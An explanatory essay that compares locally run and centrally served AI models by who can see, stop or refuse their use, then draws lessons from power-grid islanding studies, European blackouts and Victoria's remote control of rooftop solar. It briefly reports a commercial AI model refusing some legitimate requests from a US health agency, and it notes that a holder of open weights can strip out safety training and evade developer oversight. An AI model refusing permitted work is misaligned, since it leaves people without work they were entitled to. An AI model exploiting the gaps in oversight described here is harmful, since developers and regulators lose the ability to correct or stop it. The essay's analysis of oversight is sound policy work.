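# Running capable AI models locally instead of centrally: resilience and oversight

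## Local and central models, and what oversight means

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude usually run as central services, in data centres owned by the developer or a cloud company, and people use them over a network. A local model is the same sort of model running on hardware that the user or the user's organization controls, which can be anything from a laptop to a private server room. It can keep working when the network fails or the developer withdraws the product, but the developer cannot see how people use it and usually cannot switch it off. Anyone choosing between the two has to weigh these effects, and it helps to know what a model physically is.

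### Weights, inference and access over a network

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. In training, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For a leading system, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building the system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of numbers. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI in which the model consists of this file, the layout of the network and the code for running it.

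Inference means running the finished model. A computer takes a user's question and uses the model's weights to compute an answer. The developer does not have to be involved. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model for as long as the computer lasts, and can copy the weights like any other file.

A developer that wants to keep control therefore keeps the weights file and sells access to the model. Customers use the model through an app or a web page, and programmers can connect other software to it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The weights stay on the developer's machines, which receive each request, run inference and send back the answer.

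A central service also gives customers more than the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Many systems include filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters are separate programs, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models with published weights, warns that some businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match those around OpenAI's products.

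### Open or closed, local or central

Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights from users. Whether a model is local or central depends instead on whose computer does the inference. People often treat these two distinctions as the same because most closed models are central services and most local models are open-weight, but the other combinations exist and are important for oversight.

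Cloud companies run open-weight models for customers who do not want to maintain servers. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, calls these companies managed inference providers. Users can't easily tell such a service from a closed one, because their requests still go to somebody else's machine. A closed model can also run inside the customer's own network. A customer may want this because the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. The gap is four to seven months on the tests of hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

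"Open-weight" also differs from "open-source", although many people use the second term for both. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to study, modify and share an open-source AI system, and to use it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models do not meet this standard. Bengio and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, which come with a restrictive licence and without the training code. Cooley's lawyers have found that open-weight licences are increasingly custom-written, and may limit commercial use or forbid using a model's answers to train a competing model.

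I don't think this difference matters much for oversight, because neither the licence nor the training data changes who can watch or stop a copy that is already running. The licence matters more to a business that intends to rely on a model for years, and Cooley advise having a plan in case its terms change.

### Seeing, stopping and refusing

Oversight here means the ability of someone other than the user to see how people use a model, stop that use, or refuse particular requests. Seeing can involve reading requests and answers or keeping a record of suspicious ones. Stopping ranges from banning one account to switching the model off or replacing it with a corrected version. Refusing blocks a single request while the service continues for the rest. One of these abilities can exist without another. A company may log every request and block none of them, and a model on a laptop that nobody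 monitors may still have been trained to refuse to help with a bomb.

Someone choosing a model will mostly meet five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can see use | Who can stop it | Who can refuse a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model served by its developer | The developer; an employer that logs its staff's requests | The developer, for one user or for all; an employer, for its own staff | The developer, through training, filters and terms of use; an employer, through its own filters |
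| Open-weight model served by a cloud company | The cloud company, within the limits of its contract; an employer that keeps logs | The cloud company, on its own machines only, since the customer can take the same weights elsewhere; an employer, for its own staff | The cloud company, through filters and terms of use; the developer, only through training before release |
| Closed model inside a customer's isolated network | The customer and any contractor that runs the model for it | The customer; the developer can only withhold the next version | The customer, through filters; the developer, through training before delivery and through the contract |
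| Open-weight model on an organization's own servers | The organization, if it sets up logging | The organization | The organization, through filters; the developer, through training that the organization can undo |
| Model on a laptop or phone | The user; an employer that manages the device | The user; an employer that manages the device | The developer, through training that the user of an open-weight model can undo; an employer that manages the device |

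A government seldom holds any of these controls, except over its own staff. It usually has to act through the company, employer or person who holds them.

The closed model in an isolated network is the least familiar of the five, but a lawsuit has made it unusually well documented. Early in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disagreed with the US Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) over two uses that Anthropic's terms forbade: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares the commercial Claude with Claude Gov, the version for national security customers.

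The commercial version has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps the training, because it is in the weights. A monitor still gives requests a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The usage policy still applies as a contract, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic cannot view the department's requests or, once the model is in place, "access, alter, or shut down" it.

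Much of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, who had good reason to play down the company's reach. I still think it is reliable, because the government offered nothing to rebut it and changed its own position during the case. On March 17 an under secretary, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might shut off the model before or during a military operation. Michael's next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim, and the government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

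The remaining concern was the next version. Nobody can patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. In a separate case under a different statute, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department on September 25, by two votes to one. Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch". According to the part of the opinion given in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges replied that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber". *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October and that the case was still open in November.

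The two rulings are consistent on the technical point. A developer that serves its own model can intervene at any time, while one that hands over a sealed-off copy can do so only by delivering a new model. In this case, the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. A customer willing to keep using an older model could avoid even that influence by declining the update.

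A customer running an open-weight model on its own servers does not need the developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a government running OpenAI's gpt-oss models in networks cut off from the outside, with no relationship with OpenAI and "no usage policy to negotiate". This is slightly too strong, because OpenAI did publish a usage policy with the models, though no one has to negotiate it. OpenAI also concedes in its model card that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for better safety documents, includes among its standard disclosures for such models that no technical mechanism exists to enforce limits on use. The developer's remaining influence is through the model's training, and a determined holder can remove the effects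 of that training.

Laptops and phones take this furthest, since there may be no organization between the user and the model. In February 2026 the developers of Qwen3.5 published small open-weight models with official installation instructions and compressed versions for local use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the release as a sign that people without powerful computers now have meaningful access to open-weight models. According to the paper, laws that apply above a certain amount of computing power work well for regulating the companies that train the largest models, but give regulators less control over small, downloadable models. Rules about the finished product and its use may still apply to these models.

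### Whose oversight

Whether local models reduce oversight therefore depends on whose oversight is meant. If a bank moves from a developer's central service to an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can no longer see or block the bank's requests. The bank, however, may gain control. Every request now passes through machines it owns, so it can log them all, write its own filters and decide when to change versions. According to Cooley, the bank also becomes responsible for access controls, usage monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and the handling of security flaws. If it neglects these responsibilities, nothing replaces the developer's oversight.

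A diligent employer can catch staff who misuse the model, but it is a poor substitute for an outsider when the organization as a whole is doing the harm. Only outside oversight helps in that case, and it is the kind of oversight that running models locally weakens most.

A developer's oversight can get in the way of legitimate users, although the developer may be able to fix the problem. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of malice or even negligence in the refusals, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The Department of War did not want to depend on a developer in this way. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over"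 it.

The state had two roles in that dispute, as an employer and as a lawmaker. As an employer, it could stop its own staff from using Claude without Anthropic's help. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to cease using the company's technology on February 27, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude at once, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security gave instructions for firewall blocks. The Department of War, whose contractors had built Claude into other products, gave its branches up to 180 days to remove it. As a lawmaker, the state can reach every user of a central service by ordering one company to act, but with local models it has to find the people who hold the copies.

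### Continuity

Continuity is the ability to keep a needed service going through a failure or a cut-off. It is narrower than what Bengio and colleagues call resilience, which also includes preventing shocks, recovering from them and adapting afterwards. It is closest to what they call absorption, which means maintaining critical functions during a shock. For a clinic that uses a model to draft its notes, continuity might mean that drafting continues through a two-day network failure, perhaps with a weaker model.

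According to AISI, one benefit of open-weight models is that the provider cannot change or withdraw them once they are in use. But AISI also lists the ability to withdraw a model among the safety measures that open release permanently gives up. An outsider who cannot take the model away from the clinic cannot take it away from a criminal either. A local copy also does not protect its users from every restriction. The February order was addressed to the agencies using Claude and would have bound them wherever the model ran.

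A person choosing between a local and a central model needs to know which parts of seeing, stopping and refusing disappear when the model moves onto the user's hardware, and which of them somebody can keep by contract, by engineering or by having the employer do the work.

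## What power-grid studies found about decentralizing and islanding

Electricity supply involves a similar choice. A town can draw power from a few large, distant plants or from many small ones nearby, and a town with its own generators may be able to keep its power on when the wider grid fails. Evidence from network models and several large blackouts is mixed, which is a reason for caution about assuming that local AI models are more resilient than central ones.

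### Synchronous grids and cascading blackouts

An alternating-current grid works only while its generators turn in step. All the generators in a synchronous area run at the same frequency, as Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPARC*, a study of how Europe's internet depends on its power grid. This is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. Continental Europe is a single synchronous area, so losing a power station in Portugal slightly lowers the frequency in Poland too.

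Connecting power grids lets hundreds of power stations share the burden when one of them fails, but it also lets failures spread. In a cascading blackout, one failure overloads the equipment around it, which fails in turn. For example, lightning might knock out a line, shifting the power it carried to parallel lines. If that overloads them, automatic devices disconnect them and the power shifts again. Power stations that can no longer send out their electricity switch off to protect themselves, which deepens the shortage. According to *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011), the North American blackout of August 14, 2003 spread this way from a grid in Ohio to one in Michigan, then to Ontario and New York.

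### Islanding step by step

Islanding occurs when part of a grid separates from the rest and runs on its own generation. It can happen by accident, when a cascading failure cuts a region off, or by design. A microgrid is a small local network designed to island. It has its own generators or batteries and a switch where it meets the main grid, so it can run connected or alone. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What is Electric Power Resilience?* describes a hypothetical flood that shuts down a substation, after which homes with solar panels and batteries detect the loss of power and switch to islanded mode within seconds.

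A planned separation has five steps.

1. **Detect the fault.** Sensors at the connection measure voltage and frequency. The controller usually waits a moment before acting, so that a brief dip does not set off a separation.
2. **Open the switch.** This stops the local generators from trying to feed the whole failed neighbourhood, and from electrifying lines that repair crews believe to be dead.
3. **Balance supply and load.** Load means the power that customers are drawing. If it exceeds generation the frequency falls, and if generation exceeds load the frequency rises. Batteries can cover the first seconds while other generators adjust.
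4. **Shed load if supply is short.** Automatic relays disconnect some customers so that the rest keep their power. If they drop too little or act too late, the frequency keeps falling until the generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the island goes dark.
5. **Resynchronize.** Once the main grid is back, the island has to match its voltage and frequency, and the exact point it has reached in each cycle, before anyone closes the switch. Joining two grids that are out of step can damage equipment on both sides.

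The third and fourth steps need the most preparation. The owner has to build a generator and consult customers about their priorities before a fault, because there are only seconds to respond after one.

### Losing substations and lines

The argument for local generation depends largely on how heavily large grids rely on a few places. In *Structural Vulnerability of the North American Power Grid* (2004), Albert, Albert and Nakarado mapped 14,099 substations and 19,657 high-voltage lines. They then removed substations from the map and measured the connectivity loss, the average share of the continent's 1,633 power stations that a local distribution substation can no longer reach along any path of lines.

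Removing power stations did little harm beyond the loss of the stations themselves. Transmission substations, which pass power from one high-voltage line to another, mattered much more. Losing them at random caused fairly little damage, but some lie on a very large number of the shortest paths through the grid. Albert and colleagues called this number a substation's load, and found that 1% of substations had a load of a million or more. When they removed the highest-load substations first, losing 4% of substations cut connectivity by up to 60%.

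In a real cascade, failures change the load on the remaining substations. To imitate this, the researchers removed the ten substations with the highest load, recalculated the load on the rest, and repeated the process. With this method, removing 2% of substations cut connectivity by almost 60%, and removing about 8% left practically every distribution substation without power.

A town that can still reach four in ten power stations may have all the electricity it needs, so a 60% loss of connectivity does not mean that 60% of customers lose power. The model also ignores line capacity, which makes it a best case in that respect. Albert and colleagues recommend more generation close to customers as a remedy, but they did not simulate it.

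*Islanding the power grid on the transmission level* gives a more hopeful picture of a broken-up grid because it considers the balance of energy supply and demand as well as the grid's layout. Many of the fragments left by an outage could sustain themselves if their generators adjusted their output. According to the study, a grid's stability shouldn't be judged from its layout alone, since removing carefully chosen lines can leave more working islands than removing lines at random. A larger share of renewable generation made a fragment more likely to survive if operators could control the fluctuations, perhaps with storage.

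In *Self-Organized Synchronization in Decentralized Power Grids*, Rohden, Sorge and colleagues (2012) simplified the British grid to 120 points joined by 165 lines, with ten large power stations and 110 consumers. They then replaced the large stations one at a time, each with ten randomly placed generators a tenth of the size.

The decentralized versions had fewer critical lines, meaning lines whose loss would knock the grid out of step. In one example, replacing a single station made two critical lines dispensable, while six others stayed critical. The researchers' rough explanation is that a large station sends all its output through a few lines, and when one fails, often no nearby path can take over.

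Replacing large generators with small ones also made the grid more sensitive to disturbances. Rohden and colleagues raised every consumer's demand for five seconds and checked whether the grid recovered. As small generators replaced large ones, the largest surge the grid could recover from shrank. Even so, every version recovered from surges of a few times the normal load, so the loss seems modest compared with the gain in tolerance of broken lines.

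### Kim and Arenas on synchronization

The British model also suggested that a decentralized grid needs less transmission capacity to synchronize. Kim and Arenas (2026), in *Decentralization can hinder frequency synchronization in power grids through multiple phase transitions*, argue that this is not always true. Earlier models usually kept each point's inertia and damping fixed, regardless of how much power it produced. In practice, larger conventional generators have more inertia, while many solar and wind installations have little or none, although their electronics can imitate it.

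Their model, like the earlier ones, uses the swing equation, which describes how each point (or node) in a grid speeds up and slows down:

$$I_n \frac{d\omega_n}{dt} = P_n - D_n \omega_n - \lambda \sum_m A_{nm} \sin(\theta_n - \theta_m)$$

- $\theta_n$ is the phase of node $n$, or how far it is ahead of or behind a reference that turns at exactly the grid's frequency.
- $\omega_n$ is the speed at which that phase changes, which is the node's deviation from the grid's frequency. The left side of the equation contains the rate at which this deviation grows or shrinks.
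- $I_n$ is inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machinery to a change of speed.
- $D_n$ is damping, which works like friction and calms oscillations.
- $P_n$ is net power, which is positive where a node generates more than it consumes and negative where it consumes more.
- $\lambda$ is the coupling strength, which stands for the capacity of the lines. Here every line has the same capacity.
- $A_{nm}$ is 1 if a line joins nodes $n$ and $m$, and 0 otherwise.
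- The sine gives the flow out of node $n$ along a line, and it has a minus sign because sending power out slows a node down. Power flows from the node that is ahead to the one that is behind, and the flow grows with the gap until they are a quarter of a cycle apart. Past that point it weakens, so the line becomes worse at pulling them back together.

The equation also shows why an island has to balance its supply and load. Power that flows out of one node flows into another, so adding up the equations for the whole grid cancels the sine terms. *Impact of network topology on synchrony of oscillatory power grids* (Rohden, Sorge and colleagues, 2013) uses this to show that a steady state requires total generation to equal total consumption. Strong lines inside an island therefore can't make up for missing generation.

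Kim and Arenas placed 1,024 nodes on a honeycomb lattice, where each node has three neighbours, roughly as in real transmission grids. Every node consumes one unit of power. A randomly chosen share $p$ of the nodes also have generators, each producing $1/p$ units, so total supply always matches demand. If $p$ is one quarter, for example, 256 nodes each generate four units, use one and send out three. Raising $p$ decentralizes the grid without changing its lines. Each node's inertia and damping grow with the power it produces and consumes.

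For each value of $p$, the researchers started with no coupling and raised it in steps, letting the grid settle each time, until every node ran at the same frequency. The coupling at that point is the synchronization threshold. A lower threshold means the grid can synchronize with weaker lines. The researchers averaged the results over 100 random placements of the generators.

As generators spread out, the threshold first fell, as in the earlier studies, then rose again beyond an intermediate level of spread. When roughly 60% to 80% of the nodes had generators, the grid also synchronized in two stages. With generators at 19 of every 32 nodes, a large share of the nodes without generators suddenly synchronized with the rest at a coupling of about 6. The others joined gradually, and the whole grid was synchronized only at about 10. The two stages remained when consumers had much less inertia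 than generators, which is more realistic.

However, the rise disappeared when damping was stronger or when the researchers started with a synchronized grid and weakened the coupling. The result therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of synchronizing many scattered generators more than the difficulty of keeping them synchronized.

The effect also weakened when Kim and Arenas replaced identical generators and consumers with real data, using the rated outputs of 30,757 solar installations in the United Kingdom and the electricity use of 5,567 London households. The two stages were no longer sharp, and the threshold stayed nearly constant over a broad range of decentralization, so spreading generation further within that range neither helped nor hurt synchronization. This result is probably a better guide for planners than the fall and rise on the idealized lattice, although the power lines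 in this version still formed a honeycomb.

### Mixed and changing generation

A mix of large and small generators can withstand sudden surges in demand better than either kind alone. In a 2013 study, Rohden and colleagues supplied 100 consumers from different combinations of the two, on three layouts of lines, and a mix withstood surges best on all three. The researchers suggest that large plants contribute inertia, while small ones spread generation around the grid. No layout lost synchrony until surges reached at least five times normal consumption.

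Mixing large and small power plants does not bring every advantage of decentralization. On a square lattice, the most regular layout, the line capacity needed for synchronization stayed at about 3.2 times one consumer's demand as long as one large plant remained, because the lines around that plant had to carry its whole output. The required capacity fell to about one consumer's demand only when no large plants were left.

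All of these models fix the generators' output in advance, but real solar panels produce nothing at night. Smith, Cattell and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of renewable energy incorporation on power grid stability and resilience*, used household consumption and solar data to model a grid through the day. The grid's resilience rose and fell with demand and sunshine, and sometimes dropped substantially when the active generators were highly clustered. The University of Nottingham's summary of the research, *New study reveals small-scale renewable energy sources could cause power failures* (2022), reports that having many small generators made the grid more robust in every case in theory, but that the grid did not reach the best conditions for this when modeled with smart-meter data.

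According to the University of Nottingham, households used batteries only to lower their own bills, which did little to reduce the risk of a network failure. The researchers recommend scheduling the batteries' output with the grid's resilience in mind. That would require some coordination of equipment owned by thousands of separate people, so a grid with very decentralized hardware may still need someone to coordinate it.

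### How many connections to keep

Islanding is an extreme case of the more general question of how closely a local grid should connect with its neighbours. Brummitt and colleagues studied this question with a sandpile model, a standard way to simulate cascades. Grains of sand, representing load, fall at random on the nodes of a network. A node that exceeds its capacity topples and passes a grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Most cascades are small, but a few spread through nearly the whole network.

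The researchers joined two such networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network. As the share rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade toppling at least half of one network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed the excess load. Beyond that share, the chance rose again because cascades could cross between the networks more easily and each new link added capacity, which allowed more load to build up in the system.

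Complete isolation minimized small cascades but made large ones more likely. An owner who cuts every connection might therefore see fewer minor failures for years and conclude that the system is safe, even though the risk of a major failure has grown.

The number of links between networks that suits one owner may not suit the others. In the simulations, adding links between two networks made the largest cascades across both bigger, even while each network on its own became safer. When one network had less capacity than the other, its large cascades were rarest with links at about 5% of its nodes, while the stronger network's were rarest at about 30%. These levels differed because cascades that start in the stronger network do more damage in the weaker one than cascades that spread the other way.

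The model's obvious weakness is that it follows sandpile rules rather than the laws of electricity. Brummitt and colleagues found similar behaviour when they applied the same rules to maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States. Going from no connecting lines to eight, and then to sixteen, reduced the largest cascades within one of the grids. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* shows how much the choice of model can matter. Any coupling between networks made them more vulnerable in a simple model based only on the pattern of connections, but more coupling made them more robust, in all but the most extreme case, in more realistic models of smart grids, which combine power networks with computer control. The exact optimum of 7.5% should not guide planning, but the finding that isolation has drawbacks as well as benefits is more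 believable.

### The separations of 2003 and 2006

On November 4, 2006, an operator in northern Germany switched off a high-voltage line as planned, which overloaded the lines around it. Half an hour later those lines began to disconnect, and within 15 seconds the continental European grid had an unplanned split into three islands. According to Shreedhar and colleagues, all three kept power after disconnecting some customers, and operators restored the grid within two hours.

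Italy's grid separated from the rest of the continental grid in September 2003 and collapsed. The outage lasted 18 hours. The Iberian Peninsula also lost power after its grid separated in April 2025.

The clearest difference between 2003 and 2006 is how much each island was generating relative to its load when it separated. The three islands of 2006 were generating between 95% and 119% of their load. An island at 95% has to disconnect about a twentieth of its load, while one at 119% has to reduce its generation. In 2003, Italian plants were generating only 75% of the country's load, so Italy would have had to disconnect a quarter of its load at once if it relied on that alone to restore balance.

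A shortage of power plants does not seem to have been the reason. Using present-day figures, Shreedhar and colleagues found that installed capacity is 1.30 times load in Italy and between 1.06 and 1.34 times load in the areas of the three 2006 islands. By this measure, Italy looks as capable of running alone as the islands that survived, but capacity that is idle at the moment of separation helps little if it takes too long to start.

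The same researchers simulated a much worse break-up, in which the 5% of substations most central to the European grid fail and the grid splits into 646 islands. They measured the damage as the share of internet exchange sites (where networks pass traffic to one another) that would lose power. The failed substations alone would cut power to only 0.1% of these sites. If every island except the largest then collapsed, 51.7% would lose power, compared with 14.6% if each island with enough controllable capacity for its load survived. Most of the damage comes from islands that cannot support themselves, and much less from the original fault. The 14.6% estimate may be optimistic because it is based on installed capacity, a measure by which Italy would wrongly have been expected to keep its power.

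### Lasting through a long outage

An island that survives the first minute must still power itself if the main grid stays down for days. A building with its own generator is a very small island and faces the same problem. Shreedhar and colleagues describe data centres that run on batteries until their generators start, and then on stored fuel. An industry standard requires enough fuel for 12 hours. The 2025 blackout in Spain lasted 16 hours, but eight operators kept their Iberian data centres running, either because they had larger reserves or because their local supply returned early.

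A disaster can also interrupt fuel supplies. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) notes that diesel and propane usually arrive by truck, and severe events may close the roads. Stored diesel also needs maintenance. Natural gas comes by pipeline and avoids both problems, but sites do not usually store it, so a gas generator is only as reliable as the pipeline. Solar panels and wind turbines need no fuel deliveries, but they produce so little power for the space they occupy that it is hard to fit enough of them near a hospital or water plant to keep it fully supplied.

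Batteries can fill the gaps, but BSGIP's *Microgrids for resilience?* (2024), an Australian study, found batteries large enough for an extended outage prohibitively expensive. Communities also had no way to earn money from the added resilience, and often expected more from a microgrid than it could deliver for the cost. The study concludes that microgrids can address at best one component of resilience, since people's vulnerability also depends on their social and economic circumstances.

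A smaller load makes all of this less expensive. If a clinic decides in advance to power its refrigerators and a few lights but not its air conditioning, the same diesel or batteries can last several times as long. An islanded grid can keep running only if it has enough supply of its own and someone has planned which loads to drop.

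## How grid operators keep control of generators they do not own

A grid operator has to keep supply and load in balance every second, but homeowners and businesses own a growing share of the supply. A large power station has meters the operator can read and staff it can phone, which a house with solar panels usually lacks. The operator sees only net load, which is what a neighbourhood uses minus what its panels produce, so solar panels switching off on a thousand roofs look the same as a thousand households turning on their ovens.

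One rooftop solar system makes no difference to a grid, but 30% of homes in the Australian state of Victoria had solar panels by June 2024, according to the *Customer fact sheet* from DEECA, the state's energy department. Grid operators manage these generators partly through settings that manufacturers build into every device and partly through remote commands.

### What the Iberian inquiry found

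Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. The panel's official summary, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and describes it as the first of its kind.

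The collapse was new because excessive voltage drove it. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell they absorbed less and the voltage rose. The high voltage triggered protective devices that disconnected generators, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the loss at more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. The peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid only at the end of this sequence.

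In the minute before the first large disconnection in the Iberian blackout, 208 megawatts (MW) of small, distributed wind and solar generation went offline, and net load on the local distribution grids rose by about 317 MW. The panel could not explain this rise in its first report, in October 2025. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the cause may have been rooftop solar switching off, a real increase in demand, or both.

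Better evidence came from the makers of inverters, the devices that turn the direct current from solar panels into alternating current. Two of them volunteered data, according to pv magazine, while the local distribution companies had no production figures for generators below 1 MW. The manufacturers' data showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that some disconnected while that voltage was still within its limits, but the panel could not investigate this in depth.

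ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's slides, explains why losing rooftop generation raised the voltage instead of lowering it. Homes that had been using their own solar power began to draw from the transmission grid, which changed the flows across the country and left some long-distance lines carrying less power. A lightly loaded high-voltage line tends to raise the voltage around it.

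Small generators accounted for a modest share of the loss. An earlier set of slides, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), puts the two early changes at about 525 MW in total, roughly a fifth of the overall loss, and some of that may have been ordinary demand. Most of the rest came from larger plants that the operator knew about, some of which disconnected too early because of their protective settings. Spain also had equipment for absorbing reactive power that could have helped, but 42% of its capacity was disconnected at 12:32 and staff had to switch it by hand. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, so better visibility alone would not have been enough. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects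 the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse, but its lessons for Britain include the need to know what distributed generation is doing.

Poor visibility also hampered the investigation. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some plant owners had no fault recordings and that its sequence of events may omit some disconnections. Its author, Paul McArdle, therefore wonders how complete the panel's list of root causes is.

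The lack of control over generators also caused trouble during the recovery. Operators restarted parts of Spain as small separate grids, called islands, and several attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia. According to Power Magazine, renewable generators that nobody could control made the islands hard to keep stable. If an operator reconnects a street full of solar panels too early, their output can unbalance supply and demand on a small island and black it out again.

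The panel's recommendations, which are not binding, would give operators real-time information about small generators, down to the level of individual local lines. Grid companies and power producers would hold regular joint drills and test every three years whether plants can restart and run an isolated part of the grid. Control rooms and key generators would have at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public telephone networks.

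Operators can also plan for generators whose protection settings they cannot see. Albustami and Taha developed a method that predicts, for each possible disturbance, whether the voltage at any generator's protective device will pass the device's limit before the grid's controls can respond. Where a device's settings are unknown, the method uses a range of possible values and classifies the generator as safe only if it would be safe across the whole range. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, no generator classified as safe disconnected within the period the method covered.

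### Why small generators disconnect by themselves

Some control works without communication. In the United States, the technical standard IEEE 1547-2018 covers small generators that connect to the grid. If part of the grid unexpectedly separates from the rest, the standard requires a generator still feeding that part to detect the separation and disconnect within two seconds. The grid operator and the generator's owner can agree to extend the limit to as much as five seconds.

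*A Primer on the Unintentional Islanding Protection Requirement in IEEE Std 1547-2018* (Narang, Gonzalez and Ingram, 2022) gives two main reasons for the rule. Islanding is dangerous for repair crews, and small generators may be unable to hold the right voltage and frequency on their own, which can damage the equipment of everyone on the island.

An inverter can often detect an island passively, because voltage and frequency swing when the grid connection is lost. This fails if the panels are producing almost exactly what the neighbourhood is using, since very little changes. Modern inverters therefore also test the grid by making small disturbances, such as trying to nudge the frequency. A large grid hardly responds to these, so a clear response indicates an island, and the inverter shuts down.

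Engineers have long disagreed about how often such islands would form without this protection. Narang and colleagues quote a 2002 study for the International Energy Agency in which Bas Verhoeven complained that, for lack of data, the debate was based on "personal feelings" and intuition. With the rule in place, no one has to settle the question, and operators don't have to find each island and send a command.

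Deliberate islands are allowed, and the two-second limit does not apply to them, but the requirements depend on whose wires they use. NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives*, written for rural electricity cooperatives, distinguishes a local power system, which lies entirely within one site or group of sites, from the public network that serves it. A hospital can disconnect from the street and run on its own generators because they power nothing beyond its switch. An island that includes public lines must be planned with the grid operator, who is responsible for the crews and the other customers.

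Automatic disconnection can make a disturbance worse when many devices do it at once. This happened with the rooftop systems in Spain, although they were responding to high voltage, which is a separate protection from island detection. Disconnecting protected each inverter, but the combined effect worsened the disturbance. The Iberian panel now wants small solar systems to stay connected through short periods of high voltage. A default that is safe for one device also needs to be checked for its effect when a hundred thousand devices follow it in the same minute.

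### Victoria's emergency backstop

In Victoria, rooftop solar can cause a different problem by producing too much power. On a mild, sunny public holiday, panels generate a lot of power while people use little, and the surplus can push the grid outside its safe limits. Since October 2023 the state has required new solar systems to accept a remote command to reduce their output, which it calls the emergency backstop.

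The first stage covered systems above 200 kilovolt-amperes (kVA, roughly the same as kilowatts), which means large commercial roofs. The second began on October 1, 2024 and covers everything smaller, including houses. It applies to new systems and to old ones whose owners replace the inverter. DEECA's *Requirements for Distributed Solar* (2025), a guide for the industry, describes how it works:

1. The installer fits an approved inverter and connects it to the internet by cable, Wi-Fi or SIM card. A licensed electrical inspector checks the work, switches the system on and sends a certificate to the distributor, the company that runs the local lines. The distributor's server then tests whether it can control the inverter.
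2. When demand falls towards a dangerous level, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the wider power system, issues public warnings. It first tries other measures, such as ordering power stations to change their output.
3. As a last resort, AEMO directs a distributor to use the backstop. The distributor does not decide this for itself.
4. The distributor's server sends a new limit to the inverters. The message may go straight to each one or pass through a cloud service run by the manufacturer or another company.
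5. The inverters first cut only exports, meaning the surplus that flows from the house to the grid. If that is not enough, the distributor can stop the panels from generating altogether for a short period.

The distributor must test the system two to four times a year. Each year it must also publish how many systems it can control, their total capacity, and how long its server was down without warning. These figures let outsiders judge whether the backstop would work. Without the outage figure, a distributor could report many controllable panels even if its server was often down.

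The cost to households is small. DEECA expects emergency use to cost them less than one Australian dollar a year in lost export payments. A customer page from the distributor Powercor, *Emergency backstop for minimum system load events*, gives a government prediction of $4 to $7 a year for the changes as a whole.

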